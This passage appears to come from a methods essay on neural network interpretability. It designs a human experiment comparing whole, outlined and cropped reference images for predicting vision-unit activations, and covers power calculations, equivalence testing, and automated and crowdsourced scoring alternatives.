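Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on no more than a fifth. These features had already passed the check on shortened examples, so missing context probably doesn't explain most of the failures. One known cause is that a general feature doesn't activate where a more specific one does. For example, a "maths" feature might not activate on algebra because another feature covers it. Average sensitivity was also lower in autoencoders with more features.

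The new texts might have been bad imitations, so people compared some of them with the real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating examples, and only one as unrelated. They also rated 83% of 24 real activating examples as indistinguishable, so they could hardly tell the two kinds of text apart.

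The raters compared texts of one length, so the result doesn't show whether longer excerpts would have helped. It does suggest that better contrasting examples could come from texts that resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature. The lowest-ranked photographs in the image experiments were unlikely to include such near misses. A person who saw a few of these texts beside the usual excerpts would at least learn that "watermelons" was too broad, even if they still couldn't tell exactly what activates the feature.

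## How to test whether example size matters

A direct test would vary how much of each photograph people see, keep the photographs and their number the same, and measure how well people understand the unit. A search of machine learning preprints found no such experiment, but it didn't cover psychology or human-computer interaction venues, where one may exist.

A few studies come close to testing whether example size matters. In *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023), five people looked at the patches that activated a neuron most and described what they had in common, but the purpose was to compare neurons, not to compare patches with whole photographs. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* gives two examples in which crops alone misled a program that writes descriptions. For one early neuron, the crops suggested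 only "blue", while the whole pictures suggested "aquatic". In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), 80 people per experiment saw objects with varying amounts of their surroundings, but they named the objects and did not predict a unit's activation.

### Four displays of the same photographs

The experiment needs four displays, all made from the same reference photographs. Each display changes one thing compared with the one above it.

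| Display | What people see | What the change from the row above tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | The full photograph | |
| Outlined | The full photograph with a thin box around the active region | Marking the region |
| Crop | Only the contents of the box | Removing the surroundings |
| Tight crop | The middle of the box, half as wide | Showing a smaller region |

The box should be the smallest square around the unit's most active position that preserves 80% of the activation when the researcher replaces everything outside it. The tight crop covers a quarter of that area and will often fail this check. It is still worth including because nobody knows whether crops that fail the check also mislead people.

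For some units, especially in vision transformers, the box will cover nearly the whole picture. The researcher should keep these units and report them separately, because leaving them out would make crops look more useful than they are.

The results would be hard to interpret without the outlined display. In these invented results, the score for whole photographs is always 80%.

| Whole | Outlined | Crop | Likely explanation |
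|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 85% | Knowing where to look helps, and the surroundings make no difference |
| 80% | 80% | 85% | The surroundings distract people even when they know where to look |
| 80% | 85% | 80% | Knowing where to look helps, but losing the surroundings cancels the gain |

An experiment that used only whole photographs and crops couldn't distinguish the first two rows and would show no effect in the third.

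Each of the four displays should be tested with one, three and nine strong examples, which makes 12 combinations. Every combination should also include three contrasting examples, so that only the number of strong examples changes within each display, unlike in the comparison of one photograph with eighteen.

The contrasting examples need the same treatment as the strong ones. If people saw crops of fish scales next to whole photographs of other fish, the two panels would differ in how much of each photograph they showed, as well as in content. The researcher can crop or outline each contrasting photograph around the position where the unit responds most.

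Contrasting examples should also come from the same object category as the strong ones, which was only partly possible in the experiments on neurons and directions. A larger pool of photographs would help, such as ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 in each category. If a unit ignored category, the lowest-ranked 0.8% of the training set would include about ten photographs from each category. That is enough for three contrasting examples and a query, even if the unit's preferences make some categories rarer among the lowest-ranked photographs.

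The queries should always be full-size, because the aim is to predict how the unit responds to the pictures the network receives. If the queries were crops too, people could match one patch of texture to another. Full-size queries give whole references a small advantage, because whole photographs look more like each other than like crops. If people still predict better with crops, the evidence for crops is stronger. For each unit, every display should use the same pairs of queries, including some with moderate activations and some, like the carp and the catfish, that people can't solve by category.

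Much of the procedure can come from the nine-network study by Zimmermann and colleagues. They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because CNNs usually have more units in later layers, and sampling from all units at once would select too few from early layers. No participant saw the same unit twice, which is even more important here because anyone who had seen the whole photographs for a unit would find its crops easier to interpret. Each person should also see only one of the 12 combinations, and another group should see no references.

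### Size on the screen

The researcher has to decide whether to enlarge the crops. Suppose the whole photographs are 224 pixels wide and the page shows them at 300. At the same magnification, a 56-pixel crop would be 75 pixels wide, which may be too small to see clearly. Enlarging the crop to 300 pixels would make every detail four times as wide as in the whole photograph. People might then do better because they could see a dog's eye more clearly, rather than because the rest of the dog was gone.

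The main comparison should use the same magnification for every display. One extra group could see the tight crops enlarged to the full 300 pixels. If that group does much better than the group that sees small tight crops, magnification matters, and people shown whole photographs might also do better if they could zoom in.

Resolution can cause a similar error. ImageNet photographs are often larger than the version a network receives, so a crop from the original file can show details, such as whiskers, that are too fine to appear in the network's version. The researcher should shrink the photograph to the network's input size before cropping it.

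What matters to the eye is the angle that an image covers, which depends on the viewing distance:

angle = 2 × arctan(width / (2 × distance))

A crop 2 centimetres wide covers 2.3 degrees of visual angle from 50 centimetres away but only 1.6 degrees from 70. *Putting visual object recognition in context* reports image sizes of about 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees at 50 centimetres, and notes that they may vary for online participants. Random assignment spreads this variation evenly over the groups, so it adds noise but doesn't favour one display. Participants can also hold a bank card against the screen and adjust a rectangle to match it, so the researcher can work out how large the images appear on each screen.

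### Accuracy, time and pointing

Measuring response time as well as accuracy can reveal benefits of crops that accuracy alone would miss. With unlimited time, people can make up for a cluttered photograph by studying it longer. If crops and whole photographs both lead to 80% accuracy but crops take 4 seconds per trial instead of 7, crops are the better display for a researcher with thousands of units to examine. Response times also help interpret a fall in accuracy, since people may have stopped looking sooner. Median times are safer to use than averages because some participants will leave the page open while they do something else.

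After each choice, participants should see another full-size photograph that activates the unit and click on the part they think activates it, because accuracy and time don't show whether people have found the right part of the picture. A separate photograph is better than one of the queries because people who chose the wrong query would have nothing sensible to click on.

Colin and colleagues scored such clicks against a heatmap, but the cause of an activation may lie outside the highlighted area. The researcher could instead cover a small square at the clicked position, measure how much the activation falls, and divide that by the largest fall from covering a square at any position. The scores of the group without references serve as the baseline.

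The three results may conflict. People who see tight crops might be worse at choosing the right query but better at clicking on the eye. That would suggest they found the feature but couldn't tell how much of the surrounding face it needs.

### How many people

Zimmermann and colleagues found that people scored about 80% with whole photographs, so a useful goal is to detect an improvement to 85%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance, called power, of detecting one that does. The number of independent trials each condition needs is

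n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.80 and 0.85, this is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900.

Trials from the same person aren't independent, because a careful participant does better on all of them. The design effect says how many times more trials this makes necessary:

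design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between two trials by the same person. With 40 trials per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. The condition then needs 900 × 2.95 = 2,655 trials, or 67 people. The 2023 study was of similar scale, with at least 63 people per network.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot study should check it.

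| Correlation within a person | Design effect | People per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 1.78 | 41 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 67 |
| 0.10 | 4.90 | 111 |

Longer sessions don't much reduce the number of people needed. With 80 trials per person and a correlation of 0.05, the condition would still need 56 people. Detecting smaller differences takes many more people. Telling 80% from 82% would take about 450 per condition.

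The 12 combinations, the group without references and the group with enlarged crops make 14 groups, or 938 people in total. The 2023 study kept only about 58% of its responses, so at that rate the experiment would need to recruit about 1,600 people. In a later study, Zimmermann and two colleagues paid crowdworkers $2.79 for a session of this kind, based on $15 an hour. Paying 1,600 people that amount would cost about $4,500, plus the platform's fees and pay for the extra time spent clicking.

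Testing whether cropping matters less with nine examples than with one means comparing two differences, each with its own noise. Detecting a 5-point gap between those differences takes about twice as many people in each of the four groups as detecting a 5-point difference between two groups.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher cares only about the units in the experiment. Cropping probably helps with some units and hurts with others, so a different sample of units would give a different average. Suppose the true effect of cropping varies between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 units, the average has a standard error of 15 / √84, or about 1.6 points, from the choice of units alone. This would reduce the power from 80% to about 54% for a conclusion about units in general. Adding people wouldn't remove this error, so some of the budget should go to testing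 more units.

### Showing that two displays are equally good

If crops and whole photographs score about the same, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test assumes that there is an important difference unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, such as 5 points. The displays count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because the researcher runs two tests, one for each limit, each with a 5% risk of error.

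With 67 people per condition and accuracies near 80%, the interval extends about 3.1 points on either side of the measured difference. If crops score 1 point higher, the interval runs from about −2 to +4, so the displays are equivalent by this standard. If crops score 3 points higher, it runs from about 0 to +6. In that case neither the ordinary test nor the equivalence test is significant, so the result is inconclusive.

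With only 20 people per condition, the interval would extend 5.7 points either side, so the study could easily find "no difference" but could never show equivalence within 5 points. Each condition needs 81 people for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the displays really are equal. With a 3-point limit, each condition would need 225 people.

It would be better to set the equivalence limit as a share of the benefit of whole photographs, for example a quarter, than to use the same number of points for every task. If whole photographs raised accuracy from 55% to 80%, the limit would be about 6 points. By a rough calculation from the published margins, the blurred photographs in the 2021 occlusion study would have passed a 5-point equivalence test against whole photographs, but passing would mean little because the benefit of whole photographs in that study was only 7 points.

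### Replacing people with image similarity

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, in which a program does the forced-choice task. The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Computing this score is much cheaper than recruiting 1,600 people.

For each query q, the program calculates the average similarity to the strong references and subtracts the average similarity to the contrasting ones:

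m(q) = similarity to strong references − similarity to contrasting references

It then converts the advantage of the correct query into a probability of choosing it:

p = σ(α × [m(correct query) − m(other query)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when there is no advantage. The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises, and the researchers set it using human scores for 5% of the units. A unit's final score is the average of p over 20 trials.

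On units that people had already tested, the score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy. Even a perfect prediction would have reached only about 0.82, because human accuracy on each unit was estimated from about 30 noisy answers. In a new experiment with 236 people, Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to pick the untested units predicted to be the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in each of two networks. People did best on the predicted easy units, worse on random ones and worst on the predicted hard ones.

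Scoring all the units of a network takes an average of less than an hour on one graphics card. The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and estimated that having people do the same work would cost over a billion dollars.

They validated the score on whole photographs and synthetic images but not on crops, where it may not work because DreamSim compares the overall look of two images. A patch of scales looks very different from a whole fish in a river, so cropping could lower the score even if people immediately recognise the scales on the fish. A researcher who chose the extent with the highest score might mostly be choosing the references that look most like full-size queries. The score also doesn't measure how much time people need or where they would click.

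The 0.80 correlation measures how well the score predicts which units are easy, but the score could still be wrong about whether crops make a given unit easier. To validate it for this purpose, a researcher would need human results for the same units with both displays, and would then check whether the change in the score predicts the change in accuracy.

Until then, the score could help choose units for the human experiment. The easiest units in the 2024 study had an average predicted accuracy of 99%, which leaves almost no room for a better display to help. An experiment with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard units would be more informative than one where most people are nearly always right.

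*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) describes a similar method, in which a similarity model looks for the odd one out among images. If all the images were crops, the model wouldn't have to compare patches with whole photographs. But the task measures whether a unit's strongest examples look alike, not whether anyone could predict the unit's activation on a new picture. The paper reports no results for crops.

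### Cheaper ratings of written descriptions

Another way to save money is to keep using human judges but ask them for fewer judgments. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a written description such as "blue feathers" fits a neuron. Crowdworkers mark the pictures that contain what the description names, and the score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations. The score covers the whole range of activations, so a description that fits only the strongest examples scores low. Labelling all 50,000 validation pictures for one description would cost about $600.

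The method saves money in two ways. First, it selects informative pictures. A uniform sample would contain very few blue feathers, so SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, estimates which pictures contain them. The method then mostly samples pictures that are likely to contribute a lot to the correlation, judging by both this estimate and the neuron's activation. To correct for the uneven sampling, it gives less weight to pictures it was more likely to select. This reduces the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13.

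The other way to collect fewer ratings is to treat each answer as uncertain evidence. The researchers estimate that crowdworkers are wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of pictures and three people look at one of them. If two say yes, a majority vote counts the concept as present, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 15%, because mistakes are common and the concept is rare. Even three yeses give only 66%. Using these probabilities instead of votes cuts the number of ratings needed per picture to about a third.

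Together, the two changes reduce the cost by a factor of about 40. The main study used 180 pictures and three raters per description, and each description cost $2.16 to test. Testing 1,000 descriptions cost $2,160, compared with about $90,000 before the changes.

The benefit of guided sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues found that it reduced the average error from 0.677 to 0.089 when SigLIP was almost perfect, but only from 0.271 to 0.268 when SigLIP did little better than guessing. They also tested only late layers of two networks. SigLIP may be less reliable in early layers, where crops are easiest to justify, because it may struggle with descriptions such as "stripes leaning left".

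Oikarinen and colleagues checked the method on ImageNet pictures with known labels, not on crops. The raters receive a finished description, so the method doesn't directly measure how well people understand reference examples. But it could score descriptions written by people who had seen different displays. Participants would study whole photographs, outlined ones or crops and write down what the unit responds to. Other people would then rate each description using full-size pictures. With 84 units, four displays and five writers for each combination, rating the 1,680 descriptions would cost about $3,600, plus the writers' pay.

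Such an experiment would also need a pilot. The best automatic descriptions in the study reached average correlations of only about 0.2. If people's descriptions scored equally low, the differences between displays might be too small to detect with five writers.
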